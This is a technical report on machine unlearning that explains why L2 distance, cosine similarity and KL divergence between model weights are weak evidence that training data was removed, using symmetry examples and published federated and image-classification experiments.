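# Why L2 distance, KL divergence and cosine similarity between model weights are weak tests of machine unlearning

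## Machine unlearning and the model retrained without the data

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers often check whether this worked by training a second model from scratch without that data and measuring how far the first model's weights are from the second's.

### What training leaves in the weights

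Those numbers are the model's weights, which many papers call "parameters". A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit's value feeds into the next. Together the weights determine the network's output for any input. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) uses image classification as an example. It comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national privacy regulators sit. In the example, the network takes in pixels and outputs a label, and training adjusts the weights until the label is right most of the time.

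The usual training procedure is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At each step the algorithm draws a small batch of training examples, works out how the model's error on that batch would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\Big|_{w_t,\,x_t}$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of all the weights after step $t$, $x_t$ is the batch, $L$ is the measure of error and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Each step starts from weights that every earlier batch helped to shape. By the end of training, one photograph's contribution is spread across all the weights and mixed with those of all the other photographs. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, describes each record's contribution as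 "diffuse" and treats tracing it as an open research problem. The model therefore has no separate entry for the photograph that could be deleted, and erasing the photograph from the training folder does not change the model.

It may also leave information about the photograph recoverable. The EDPB holds that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when the model was not designed to reproduce it, and that someone may later be able to extract it, directly or indirectly.

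### Why anyone wants data removed

Privacy law first motivated research on machine unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data under certain conditions. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) listed this among the GDPR rights that people exercise most often. CNIL, France's data protection authority, interprets the right as covering trained models as well as datasets, unless the model is anonymous. If a developer has processed data unlawfully, the EDPB says regulators can impose fines and order the erasure of part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, of the whole dataset or the model. It adds that regulators may consider remedies available to the developer, such as retraining, when they decide what is proportionate.

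CNIL considers retraining the most effective answer to an erasure request, but accepts that it can be disproportionately expensive. In its examples, a developer may in principle refuse to remove a public figure from a large language model that correctly describes such people's functions, but an insurer whose model reveals the financial settlement of a customer's claim must in principle offer that customer a remedy. Where retraining costs too much, CNIL recommends filtering the system's outputs, which leaves the data in the model. Unlearning would provide an option between expensive retraining and filtering, if it worked and developers could show that it did.

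Developers also unlearn data for reasons other than a personal request. The data may be wrong or out of date, or its owner may dispute the developer's right to use it. Developers may also want to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. The WMDP benchmark tests for this by checking whether the model has become worse at answering questions on dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and cyber security. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that removing hazardous knowledge should go by another name, because WMDP sets a policy about what the model should be unable to do and does not define a set of training records to delete. Any check that uses a retrained model needs such a set, because someone has to decide which records to leave out before retraining. If no one can list those records, there is no retrained model to compare with.

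### Three models and two sets of data

For example, *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The organisers trained a model to predict people's ages from photographs of their faces, then supposed that some of those people had asked for their pictures to be deleted. Their pictures make up the forget set, the training data whose influence unlearning should remove. All the other pictures make up the retain set, which stays in use.

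The original model is the one that learned from both sets. The retrained model starts from scratch and learns from the retain set alone, so it serves as the reference for success. The unlearned model is what an unlearning method produces by altering the original model. In symbols, if $D$ is all the training data, $S$ the forget set, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $\mathcal{U}$ the unlearning method, then

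$$\theta^o = \mathcal{A}(D), \qquad \theta^r = \mathcal{A}(D \setminus S), \qquad \theta^u = \mathcal{U}(\theta^o, S, D)$$

are the weights of the original, the retrained and the unlearned model. The competition drew 1,121 teams. Each had to get from $\theta^o$ to $\theta^u$ in roughly a fifth of the time that retraining takes.

Exact unlearning retrains without the deleted data, so the developer doesn't have to prove that the model has forgotten it. A scheme called SISA reduces the computation this takes by splitting the training data into shards and training a separate small model on each. The developer then retrains only the models whose shards contain the records to be deleted. However, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, a forget set with records in every shard requires as much computation as full retraining, and the combined model may perform worse than a single large one.

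Approximate unlearning edits the weights of the original model. Some methods run SGD in reverse on the forget set to raise the model's error on it. Others train the model briefly on the forget set with random labels. Another method logs every update during training and, when a deletion request arrives, undoes the updates that involved the record. The result is approximate because those updates also changed the starting point of every later step, and undoing them doesn't correct the later steps. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) describes the trade-off in approximate unlearning. The developer saves computation but accepts a weaker guarantee, since the edited model may still carry some influence of the data.

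### Why the reference is a distribution

Retraining on the same data can produce different models, so there is no single "retrained model". Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. The random seed is the number that determines these choices, and changing it changes the final weights. Thudi and colleagues note that even two runs with the same starting weights, data and data order can end with different weights, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic varies from run to run. In this report, "retraining variation" means the differences among models retrained on the same data with different random choices.

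The proper reference is therefore the whole distribution of models that retraining could have produced. An unlearning method also yields a distribution, since the original model it starts from was one random outcome among many and the method may make random choices of its own. Yoon and colleagues define exact unlearning as equality of the two distributions. For approximate unlearning they ask that

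$$\mathrm{Dist}(P_u, P_r) \le \tau$$

where $P_u$ is the distribution of unlearned models, $P_r$ the distribution of retrained models and $\tau$ some tolerance. They insist on retraining as the baseline but leave the choice of Dist open.

Thudi and colleagues point out an ambiguity in that choice. If a model is treated as a list of weights, unlearning succeeds when the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution of weights, or $d_{\mathbf{w}}(P_u, P_r) = 0$. If a model is treated as a function from inputs to outputs, whatever its weights, unlearning succeeds when the two have the same distribution of outputs, or $d_{\mathrm{out}}(P_u, P_r) = 0$. Retraining meets both criteria. For models with the same architecture, matching weights guarantee matching outputs because the weights determine what the model does, but the definitions don't guarantee the reverse.

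Few researchers test either condition in full, because estimating a distribution takes many training runs. The NeurIPS organisers did train many models with different seeds, and compared their predictions for each picture in the forget set. They compared predictions rather than weights partly because the models had too many weights for their statistical tests. More often, as Thudi and colleagues observe, researchers measure some difference between individual models instead of comparing distributions.

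A popular substitute based on outputs is membership inference, a test that predicts from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The test can work because models tend to be more confident on examples they were trained on. If it identifies a person's photograph as training data before unlearning but not afterwards, the photograph's influence has presumably shrunk. But the test can also wrongly flag a photograph that was not in the retrained model's training data, so the lowest possible score is not always the right target. The substitute based on weights is a parameter-space distance, a number computed from the weights of two models without running them on any input.

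### Weights in federated learning

Parameter-space distances have been especially popular in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant, or client (a hospital, say), trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting weights or updates to a central server. The server combines them, typically by averaging, and sends the shared model back for another round (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*). Federated unlearning removes data from such a model. Often a whole client withdraws, and the forget set is then all of that client's data.

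In federated learning, the server receives model weights but never sees the training records. A check that needs only weights is therefore convenient, while a check on outputs requires deciding whose data to run the model on. *Exploring Federated Unlearning* (2023), a review of the field, names L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, as the primary metric of how well an unlearned model aligns with a retrained one. The review describes such metrics as measuring the difference between the models' distributions, but an L2 distance between two models compares only one draw from each distribution.

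### The case for comparing weights

There is a reasonable argument for comparing weights. Two networks with the same architecture and identical weights give identical outputs for every input, including inputs that no tester would think of trying. An output test covers only a sample of inputs, so testers who choose the wrong photographs or a weak membership inference attack may miss information the model retains. Comparing weights doesn't require these choices. It also yields a single number, which researchers can use to rank unlearning methods.

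Thudi and colleagues add a theoretical reason for using L2 distance. In 2021 nearly every unlearning method came with its own measure of success, so researchers could not compare the claims. Thudi and colleagues proposed verification error as a common measure. It is the L2 distance between the weights of the unlearned model and those of a retrained model. Under certain assumptions about the randomness of training, a small verification error also keeps a large class of other weight-based measures small. They acknowledged that measuring it requires a retrained model, which a developer could simply use instead, and that variation between retraining runs makes the measurement noisy. To address both problems, they proposed "unlearning error", an estimate that takes less computation, needs no retrained model and tracked verification error closely in their experiments. A simpler solution to the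 first problem is for researchers to validate a method on models small enough to retrain, so that developers can then apply it to models that are too large to retrain.

Researchers still compare the unlearned model's weights with the retrained model's. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) counts measures based on loss and distance among the most common tools for evaluating unlearning. *Lethe* (2026), a benchmark for federated unlearning on medical images, reports L2 distances to the retrained model. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, between histograms of the two models' weights. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of weights and ignores their lengths, is also used. None of these 2026 papers relies on weights alone. *Lethe* also compares the models' predictions, and the primary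 measure in *Learning with Unlearning* is how closely the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set matches the retrained model's.

Papers seldom argue at length for how to interpret the distance between two models' weights. *SUPREME* (2026), a software framework for evaluating image unlearning, defines the metric so that a smaller distance indicates better unlearning, a larger distance indicates worse unlearning, and zero means that the weights are identical. The rule holds at zero because models with identical weights produce identical outputs. But an approximate method will hardly ever reach zero, and at any other distance the rule depends on inferring that a model has forgotten the data if the distance is small and still remembers it if the distance is large. Neither inference follows from the fact that identical weights produce identical outputs.

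## What L2 distance, cosine similarity and KL divergence compute

Researchers compare the weights of two models by writing each model's weights as a list in the same order, so that each position refers to the same connection in both models. L2 distance and cosine similarity compare the two lists position by position. "KL divergence" refers to several different calculations, some of which don't compare weights.

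### L2 distance and cosine similarity

L2 distance is Pythagoras's theorem in as many dimensions as the model has weights. For an unlearned model $\theta^u$ and a retrained model $\theta^r$, each with $d$ weights,

$$\|\theta^u-\theta^r\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\theta^u_i-\theta^r_i\right)^2}$$

The L2 distance is zero only when every weight matches, and it has no upper limit. It also grows with network size. If two networks with $d$ weights each typically differ by $\delta$ per weight, the distance between them is about $\delta\sqrt{d}$. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, a distance of 32 means a typical difference of only about 0.01 per weight. Distances from different architectures therefore can't be compared directly.

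Some researchers divide by the length of the retrained model's list of weights, $\|\theta^r\|$, to get a number that depends less on size. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, call the result the "parameter gap":

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \frac{\|\theta^u-\theta^r\|}{\|\theta^r\|}$$

A gap of 1 means the unlearned model is as far from the retrained model as a network with every weight set to zero would be.

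Cosine similarity measures the angle $\varphi$ between the two lists, treated as arrows from the origin:

$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\theta^u\cdot\theta^r}{\|\theta^u\|\,\|\theta^r\|}, \qquad \theta^u\cdot\theta^r=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\theta^u_i\,\theta^r_i$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two weight vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so higher values mean more similar weights. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists L2 distance and cosine similarity as the common ways to compare weights, but states that a smaller value of either indicates better unlearning. This is backwards for cosine similarity, though it is correct for L2 distance and would be correct for "cosine distance", which is 1 minus cosine similarity.

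Papers sometimes report both measures, as if one could confirm the other. Multiplying out the square shows how closely they are related:

$$\|\theta^u-\theta^r\|^2 = \|\theta^u\|^2+\|\theta^r\|^2-2\,\|\theta^u\|\,\|\theta^r\|\cos\varphi$$

If you know the lengths of the two lists, you can calculate the L2 distance from the cosine, or the reverse. When both lists have the same length $R$, the distance is $R\sqrt{2(1-\cos\varphi)}$, so a high cosine and a small distance are the same finding. When the lengths differ, the cosine helps separate a difference in direction from a difference in length, but it still isn't independent evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

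The identity can also help check published numbers. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a federated model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, and then removed the data of one of its ten clients. Their main text gives a parameter gap of 0.032 for their method, but their table of variants gives 1.409. If the unlearned and retrained models have weight vectors of equal length, a gap of 0.032 means a cosine of 0.9995, so the vectors point in almost the same direction, while a gap of 1.409 means a cosine of 0.007, so they are almost perpendicular. The accuracy (about 71%) and the success of membership inference (about 50%, or chance) are nearly the same in both places, so we can't tell from the model's behaviour which gap is right.

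A reader could learn little about the unlearning from either figure anyway. The method limits each update to 1% of the length of the model's weights, so the unlearned model stays close to the original. By the triangle inequality, unlearning can change the model's distance from the retrained model by at most that 1%. A gap of 1.409 would therefore have been almost the same before unlearning. A gap of 0.032 would have started between about 0.022 and 0.042, so a reader couldn't tell whether unlearning had narrowed or widened it.

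### Several calculations called KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions, $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the average of $\log(p(x)/q(x))$ over values $x$ drawn from $p$, where the ratio is how many times likelier $x$ is under $p$ than under $q$. It is zero only if the distributions are the same, and infinite if $p$ assigns some probability to values to which $q$ assigns none. Swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes the result. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

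KL divergence compares probability distributions, but a trained model's weights are a list of numbers, so researchers have to choose which distributions to compare. Unlearning researchers have made at least three different choices.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) aims for unlearning that withstands an attacker who can inspect the weights as well as the outputs. It uses KL divergence to compare the distribution of weights that training followed by unlearning could produce with a distribution of weights produced without the forget set. The paper proves that this divergence is an upper limit on the divergence between the results of any calculation an attacker might run on weights from the two distributions. A small value therefore protects even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, while a single L2 distance offers no such protection.

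The divergence is hard to estimate because each distribution covers millions of weights at once. As Thudi and colleagues note, calculating it directly means training many models without the deleted data. Golatkar and colleagues avoided this by fixing the random seed, so that training on given data always ended at the same weights, and then adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the weights of both models. For each seed, this turns each model into a Gaussian distribution centred on its weights. The divergence between two Gaussian distributions has a simple formula, and they proved that the average of this divergence over seeds is an upper limit on the one they wanted to estimate.

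If the noise has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every weight, the formula is short enough to derive here. The logarithm of a Gaussian density at $x$ is a constant minus the squared distance from $x$ to the centre, divided by $2\sigma^2$. The constants cancel when one logarithm is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\|x-\theta^r\|^2-\|x-\theta^u\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]=\frac{\left(\|\theta^u-\theta^r\|^2+d\sigma^2\right)-d\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{\|\theta^u-\theta^r\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

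where $x$ is a draw from the cloud around $\theta^u$. This is the squared L2 distance again, measured relative to the noise. A paper that reports both this divergence and the L2 distance has therefore measured one thing, just as with cosine similarity.

However, the divergence depends on how much noise is added. Two models 5.1 apart have a divergence of 13 nats when $\sigma=1$ and 0.13 nats when $\sigma=10$. With no noise, any difference gives an infinite divergence. The divergence therefore describes only the model with noise, and guarantees nothing if the developer releases the model without it. Golatkar and colleagues point out that enough noise drives the divergence to zero but makes the model useless. They therefore add more noise in some directions than others, so that the model stays accurate on the retain set. The divergence then becomes a weighted L2 distance, in which differences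 count for less in directions with more noise.

Another survey, *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), calls approximate unlearning "strong" if the distributions of weights for unlearned and retrained models are close, and "weak" if only the distributions of final outputs are close. These labels apply to whole distributions, so a small distance between one unlearned model and one retrained model doesn't establish "strong" unlearning.

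**Histograms of weight values.** *Learning with Unlearning* sorts the weights of each model into bins by size, converts the counts into shares and calculates

$$D_{\mathrm{weight}}=\sum_{k}P_u(k)\,\log\frac{P_u(k)}{P_r(k)}$$

where $P_u(k)$ and $P_r(k)$ are the shares of the unlearned and the retrained model's weights that fall in bin $k$. A histogram records how many weights have each value but not which connections they belong to. It is also the distribution of numbers within a single trained model, whereas Golatkar and colleagues considered all the models that training might have produced. A histogram comparison therefore doesn't inherit their guarantee against attackers.

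The result also depends on the choice of bins. If a bin contains some of the unlearned model's weights and none of the retrained model's, the divergence is infinite unless the researcher widens the bins or adds a small count to each. *Learning with Unlearning* acknowledges the main limitation, which is that the measure compares the overall distribution of weights and does not show that individual weights match or that the models behave alike.

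**Output distributions.** A classifier assigns a probability to each possible label. Researchers can run both models on the same inputs, calculate the KL divergence between their predicted probabilities for each input and average the results. This average depends on the chosen inputs as well as the weights, so it isn't a parameter-space distance. Mahdavi and colleagues report 0.0023 nats on CIFAR-10 test images, with the retrained model's predictions as $p$. *Learning with Unlearning* uses the unlearned model's predictions as $p$, so even two output divergences may not be comparable.

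Surveys don't always separate these calculations. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) lists KL divergence beside L2 distance as a common way to compare a retrained and an unlearned model, but describes it only as a comparison of two probability distributions. A reader needs to know whether a reported KL divergence of 0.01 was computed from noisy weights, a histogram or predictions before drawing any conclusion from it.

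### How different weights can compute the same function

A network with four weights is enough to show what the measures miss. It takes a single number $x$ and passes it to two hidden units. Each unit multiplies $x$ by an incoming weight, $b_1$ or $b_2$, and then applies the function relu, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network multiplies the results by the outgoing weights, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and adds them up:

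$$f(x)=a_1\,\mathrm{relu}(b_1x)+a_2\,\mathrm{relu}(b_2x)$$

Suppose the weights $(b_1,b_2,a_1,a_2)$ are $(1,3,2,-1)$. For positive $x$, the network's output is $2x-3x=-x$. For negative $x$, both units output zero, so the network's output is also zero.

If we swap the two hidden units, each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weight but takes the other's place in the list. The weights become $(3,1,-1,2)$ and the output for positive $x$ is $-3x+2x=-x$. The function is the same because the order in which the network adds the two units' outputs doesn't matter, but the weights now differ at every position. The squared differences are 4, 4, 9 and 9, which gives an L2 distance of $\sqrt{26}\approx5.10$. Both lists have length $\sqrt{15}$ and their dot product $\theta^u\cdot\theta^r$ is 2, so the cosine is $2/15\approx0.13$. These values satisfy the earlier identity, since $15+15-2\times2=26$. The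 histogram divergence is 0 because both lists contain the same four values.

The histogram divergence gives the right answer here only because it leaves out the weights' positions. If we exchange the incoming weights but not the outgoing ones, the list becomes $(3,1,2,-1)$. The divergence is still 0, but for positive $x$ the output is now $6x-x=5x$.

The table compares the first network with these two and two others. The histogram column applies when the bins are narrow enough to separate all the values.

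| Weights $(b_1,b_2,a_1,a_2)$ | Output for $x>0$ | L2 distance from the first network | Cosine similarity | Histogram KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,3,2,-1)$, the first network | $-x$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(3,1,-1,2)$, units swapped | $-x$ | 5.10 | 0.13 | 0 |
| $(10,3,0.2,-1)$, one unit rescaled | $-x$ | 9.18 | 0.50 | infinite |
| $(3,1,2,-1)$, incoming weights exchanged | $5x$ | 2.83 | 0.73 | 0 |
| $(2,6,4,-2)$, every weight doubled | $-4x$ | 3.87 | 1.00 | infinite |

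L2 distance and cosine similarity both rank the two networks that compute a different function as closer to the first network than the two that compute the same function. Doubling every weight leaves the cosine similarity at 1 but makes the output four times as large. In a classifier, a change like this would keep the predicted label the same but make the model more confident in it, and many membership inference tests rely on confidence.

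The swap is an example of permutation symmetry. A layer with $n$ interchangeable hidden units has $n!$ possible orders, about $10^{89}$ for 64 units, and all of them compute the same function. Reordering a network's weights doesn't change their L2 norm, so the L2 distance between the original and reordered weights is at most twice that norm. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore overstate the effect for any given network when they write that permuting hidden units can produce identical models an "arbitrarily large" distance apart.

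Rescaling a unit has no such limit. For any positive number $c$, $\mathrm{relu}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$, and so

$$\frac{a}{c}\,\mathrm{relu}(c\,b\,x)=a\,\mathrm{relu}(b\,x)$$

Multiplying a unit's incoming weight by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weight by $c$ leaves the function unchanged. The third network in the table comes from doing this to the first unit with $c=10$. The distance grows without limit as $c$ increases. The same holds in larger networks if $c$ multiplies all of a unit's incoming weights and any constant the unit adds before applying relu.

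Training often restricts rescaling more than permutation. Many developers add a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which favours the scaling at which a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are about equally large. Reordering the units doesn't change this sum, so the penalty doesn't favour any particular order. Starting the original and retrained models from the same random weights may help keep corresponding units in the same positions, but doesn't guarantee it.

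The example proves only that the measures can mislead. Whether they usually do depends on how far apart networks end up when developers retrain them on the same data.

Comparing outputs avoids both symmetries, since a swapped or rescaled network produces the same outputs. But the result depends on which inputs are tested. In the four-weight example, a tester who tried only negative inputs would get zero from all five networks and conclude that they were identical.

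### From linear models to deep networks

L2 distance came into unlearning research partly through models that have no hidden units. Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, studied linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding up the results. Each weight belongs to a named feature, and there are no hidden units to swap or rescale. Their setting also has exactly one best list of weights for any set of records, so retraining has a single correct answer.

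Distance has a clear meaning in such a model. The predictions of an unlearned and a retrained model for a record $x$ can differ by at most

$$|\theta^u\cdot x-\theta^r\cdot x|\le\|\theta^u-\theta^r\|\,\|x\|$$

A small L2 distance therefore guarantees similar predictions for every record of ordinary size.

Izzo and colleagues proved that no other update built from gradients on the deleted records' features gets closer to the retrained weights in L2 distance than their method does. The method first calculates what a retrained model would predict for each deleted record, which linear regression allows without retraining. It then adjusts the weights until the model makes those predictions. Part of the gap can remain, because updates built from these gradients can change the weights only in directions that the deleted records span.

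L2 distance adds up the differences across all features, so it can't show whether the remaining difference is spread across many features or concentrated on one sensitive feature. A second test, used alongside L2 distance, gave the deleted records an artificial feature that perfectly predicted the right answer, and measured how far each method reduced the weight on that feature.

*DeltaGrad* (2020) also uses distance to evaluate its method, which speeds up retraining by storing information from the original training run. For logistic regression, a linear model that predicts categories, the paper reports how far the method's weights and the original model's weights each are from the correct retrained weights. Readers can compare the two distances to see how much of the original gap the method has closed.

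Deep networks lack the properties that made distance informative in these cases. Izzo and colleagues suggested preserving those properties by fixing every layer except the last and retraining only that one, which is itself a linear or logistic model. The hidden units then stay the same, so each final-layer weight in one model corresponds to the same weight in the other. But the earlier layers also learned from the deleted records, and the distance between final layers doesn't measure whatever information the earlier layers retain.

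Surveys extended these measures to deep networks with little warning that different weights can compute the same function. Li and colleagues mention the need for a retrained model and the effect of rounding errors, but not this problem. They also rank comparing weights as a stronger guarantee of unlearning than comparing final outputs. That ranking makes sense when the weights are identical, but the four-weight networks show that it fails when they are merely close.

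Some recent papers report these distances while warning against them. Mahdavi and colleagues, for example, report the parameter gap but call L2 distance and cosine similarity "common but flawed" in an appendix. They cite permutation symmetry and the fact that training can produce models that behave alike but have weights that are far apart. They prefer to judge unlearning by the model's outputs.

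*SUPREME* lists "layer-wise distance" as its only measure of whether two models have the same weights. Despite the name, this is the ordinary L2 distance over all the weights. The paper tests it on photographs of 105 celebrities. In one experiment, each unlearning method had to make a model forget every photograph of one person, and the results are averages over five people and ten random seeds. A retrained model has 0% accuracy on new photographs of the removed person.

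For ResNet-18, all six methods were between 31.5 and 32.3 from the retrained model, but their accuracy on the removed people ranged from 0% to 89%. The closest method, plain fine-tuning on the retain set, was 31.52 away and still recognised the removed people 29% of the time. Two methods at 31.56 and 31.98 reduced the accuracy to 0%, the same as retraining. The method with 89% accuracy was also the furthest away, at 32.25, so the ranking by distance wasn't entirely wrong. However, the distances varied by 0.2 to 0.4 between seeds, about as much as they differed between most of the methods. Unlike *DeltaGrad*, the paper also gives no distance for the original model, so a reader can't tell whether any method moved the weights closer to the retrained model.

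The distances for a Vision Transformer, another type of image classifier, varied much more. The closest method's model was 34.0 away and recognised the removed people 18% of the time. The fine-tuned model was the furthest, at 105.3, and recognised them 0.03% of the time. It had also lost 23 percentage points of accuracy on the people it was meant to keep recognising, so its large distance may partly reflect that damage. A single distance can't distinguish damage to the rest of the model from a failure to forget. *SUPREME* cautions that a small distance between weights does not legally verify that a developer has erased anyone's data.

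## Why a large distance from a retrained model does not show that data is remembered

A large distance between an unlearned model and a retrained model is evidence that data remains only if a model that had forgotten would usually be closer. Researchers can check this without an unlearning method by retraining several models without the forget set, measuring the distances between them, and measuring how far the original model is from each. If the original model is no further from the retrained models than they are from one another, researchers can learn nothing about the forget set from a large distance.

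### An experiment with three retrained models

Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in a federated system of ten clients. They then removed one client and retrained three models from scratch on the other nine clients' data. All four models reached 95% to 96% accuracy on training data and 74% to 76% on test images.

The original model was 99.37% accurate on the removed client's images, while the retrained models scored 79.06%, 80.28% and 80.49%. The retrained models still did well because the other clients' images contain many of the same patterns. But the original model was about 19 to 20 percentage points more accurate because it had trained on the removed client's images, and a useful measure should detect that difference.

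| Measure | Original model and retrained model 0 | Retrained models 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 141.757 | 141.913 |
| KL divergence | about 0.1055 | about 0.1055 |
| Difference in forget-set accuracy | 20.31 points | 1.22 points |

The difference in accuracy is about 17 times as large in the first comparison as in the second, but the L2 distance is slightly smaller. Scoring unlearning by distance from retrained model 0 would therefore rank the untouched original model above a model that had never seen the data.

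Wei and colleagues also found cosine similarities near 0 between the retrained models. This is the same finding as the L2 distance. If two lists of weights have the same length $R$ and a cosine of 0, the identity from the previous section reduces to

$$\|\theta-\theta'\|=R\sqrt{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{141.9}{\sqrt{2}}\approx100.3$$

Any two perpendicular lists of about this length are about 142 apart, whatever data the models learned from. The two distances in the table differ by only 0.156. A difference that small would arise if the original model's list were 0.2% shorter than retrained model 1's, or if its cosine with retrained model 0's list were 0.002 instead of 0.

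Two lists of $d$ independent random numbers centred on zero also typically have a cosine within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of 0, which is 0.0003 for 11 million weights. By these measures, the retrained models were no more alike than random lists, even though they had learned the same task from the same data.

The disputed parameter gap of 1.409 from Mahdavi and colleagues, if correct, also implies nearly perpendicular weights. A weaker version of their method, without one of its main components, had a gap of 1.406, which is slightly better by this measure, but the difference is too small to support a ranking.

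Wei and colleagues don't state whether their four models started from the same random weights. Models with a shared start would normally have a cosine above 0 unless training moved the weights very far, so the near-zero cosines suggest separate starts but don't prove them. If the starts were separate, the experiment doesn't show whether a shared start would make the distance more informative. They also don't state which distributions their KL divergence compares. They list it among the measures of parameter differences, so the distributions probably come from the weights, but they could be histograms or something else.

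The experiment provides a clear counterexample to the rule that a large distance means data is remembered. It covers only one original model, one architecture and one removed client, so it can't show that distances never separate original from retrained models.

### How randomness hides the effect of the data

A short calculation shows why the forget set is so hard to see in these distances. Let $\mu_o$ and $\mu_r$ be the average weights of the original and the retrained model over all the random choices that training could make. Let $V_o$ and $V_r$ be the average squared distance of a single run from its own average. For independent runs,

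$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta^o-\theta^r\|^2=\|\mu_o-\mu_r\|^2+V_o+V_r, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\theta^r-\theta^{r\prime}\|^2=2V_r$$

where $\theta^{r\prime}$ is a second retrained model. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves $\|\mu_o-\mu_r\|^2+V_o-V_r$. The forget set can therefore affect the comparison only by shifting the average weights or by changing how much runs vary. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues the squared distances are about 20,095 and 20,139. The difference is −44, so any effect of the data is lost in a background of about 20,000.

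The average weights carry little information because hidden units are interchangeable. Random starting weights are drawn the same way for every unit in a layer, so a unit that responds to a dog's ear may be fifth in its layer after one run and fortieth after another. Over many runs, every weight between the same two hidden layers of a simple network has the same average. Most of what individual units learned from the removed client's images therefore disappears from $\mu_o$, and so from the difference between $\mu_o$ and $\mu_r$.

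Mahdavi and colleagues note that training can end in different "basins", or regions of weights with low error, which is another source of distance besides reordered units. Wei and colleagues moved the original model's weights in a straight line towards a retrained model's and measured the error along the way. They concluded that the two models lay in different basins because the error rose sharply near the original model and then fell gradually towards the retrained one.

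Separate training runs can end in different basins even when they use the same data, so a high-error barrier on the straight line between an unlearned model and a retrained one need not be a trace of the forget set. The barrier would be informative only if pairs of retrained models had none, and Wei and colleagues don't report that comparison. Even when there is a barrier on the straight line, another path between the models may have low error. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) describes earlier findings that a curved path of low error can often connect independently trained models. Two models can therefore be far apart in L2 distance and still belong to one connected region of low error.

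Thudi and colleagues tested more directly whether models further from the retrained model remember more. They built 27 sets of original, retrained and unlearned models with varied training settings. The unlearning method removed one record by undoing the logged updates that involved it. They correlated verification error, the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, with a privacy risk score, which estimates from a model's outputs how likely the record is to have been in its training data. The correlation was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100, but it would be clearly positive if models further from retraining remembered more.

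That result is also limited because the sets differed in learning rate, batch size and length of training, all of which can change distances for reasons unrelated to the record. Thudi and colleagues accept that a consistent relationship might appear under tighter conditions.

### Fixing the seed and the data order

Defenders of weight comparisons can reply that independent runs make the comparison unfair. If the original and retrained models share their starting weights and data order, much of the random variation should cancel. In the notation above,

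$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta^o-\theta^r\|^2=\|\mu_o-\mu_r\|^2+V_o+V_r-2C$$

where $C$ measures how far the two runs stray from their averages in the same direction. When the runs stay in step, $2C$ cancels most of $V_o+V_r$, and what remains is mainly the effect of the data.

Thudi and colleagues' theoretical case for verification error depends on matching training runs. They fix the starting weights and consider every order in which training could process the records. For each order, they match the run on all the data with an otherwise identical run that skips the deleted record. Their bound uses the distance between matched runs, averaged over all the orders. The bound therefore doesn't justify using a single distance between two independently trained models, which many papers report.

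Matching the training settings can't remove the rounding differences that Thudi and colleagues noted, because the order of additions can change a rounded sum. In standard double precision, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. Graphics processors calculate parts of a long sum in parallel and may combine them in a different order on each run. These tiny differences can grow as training continues. Developers can measure this effect by retraining twice with identical settings, and they can often force a fixed order of additions, though this usually slows training.

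A harder problem is that the two runs use different data, so they drift apart even with perfect arithmetic. For example, leaving out one of ten federated clients changes the average that the server sends back after the first round, so the other nine train from different weights from then on. Thudi and colleagues' "unlearning error", which estimates such knock-on effects, grew almost in proportion to the number of training steps over 7,812 steps, or five passes through the data. Matching is therefore likely to help most when training is short and the forget set is small.

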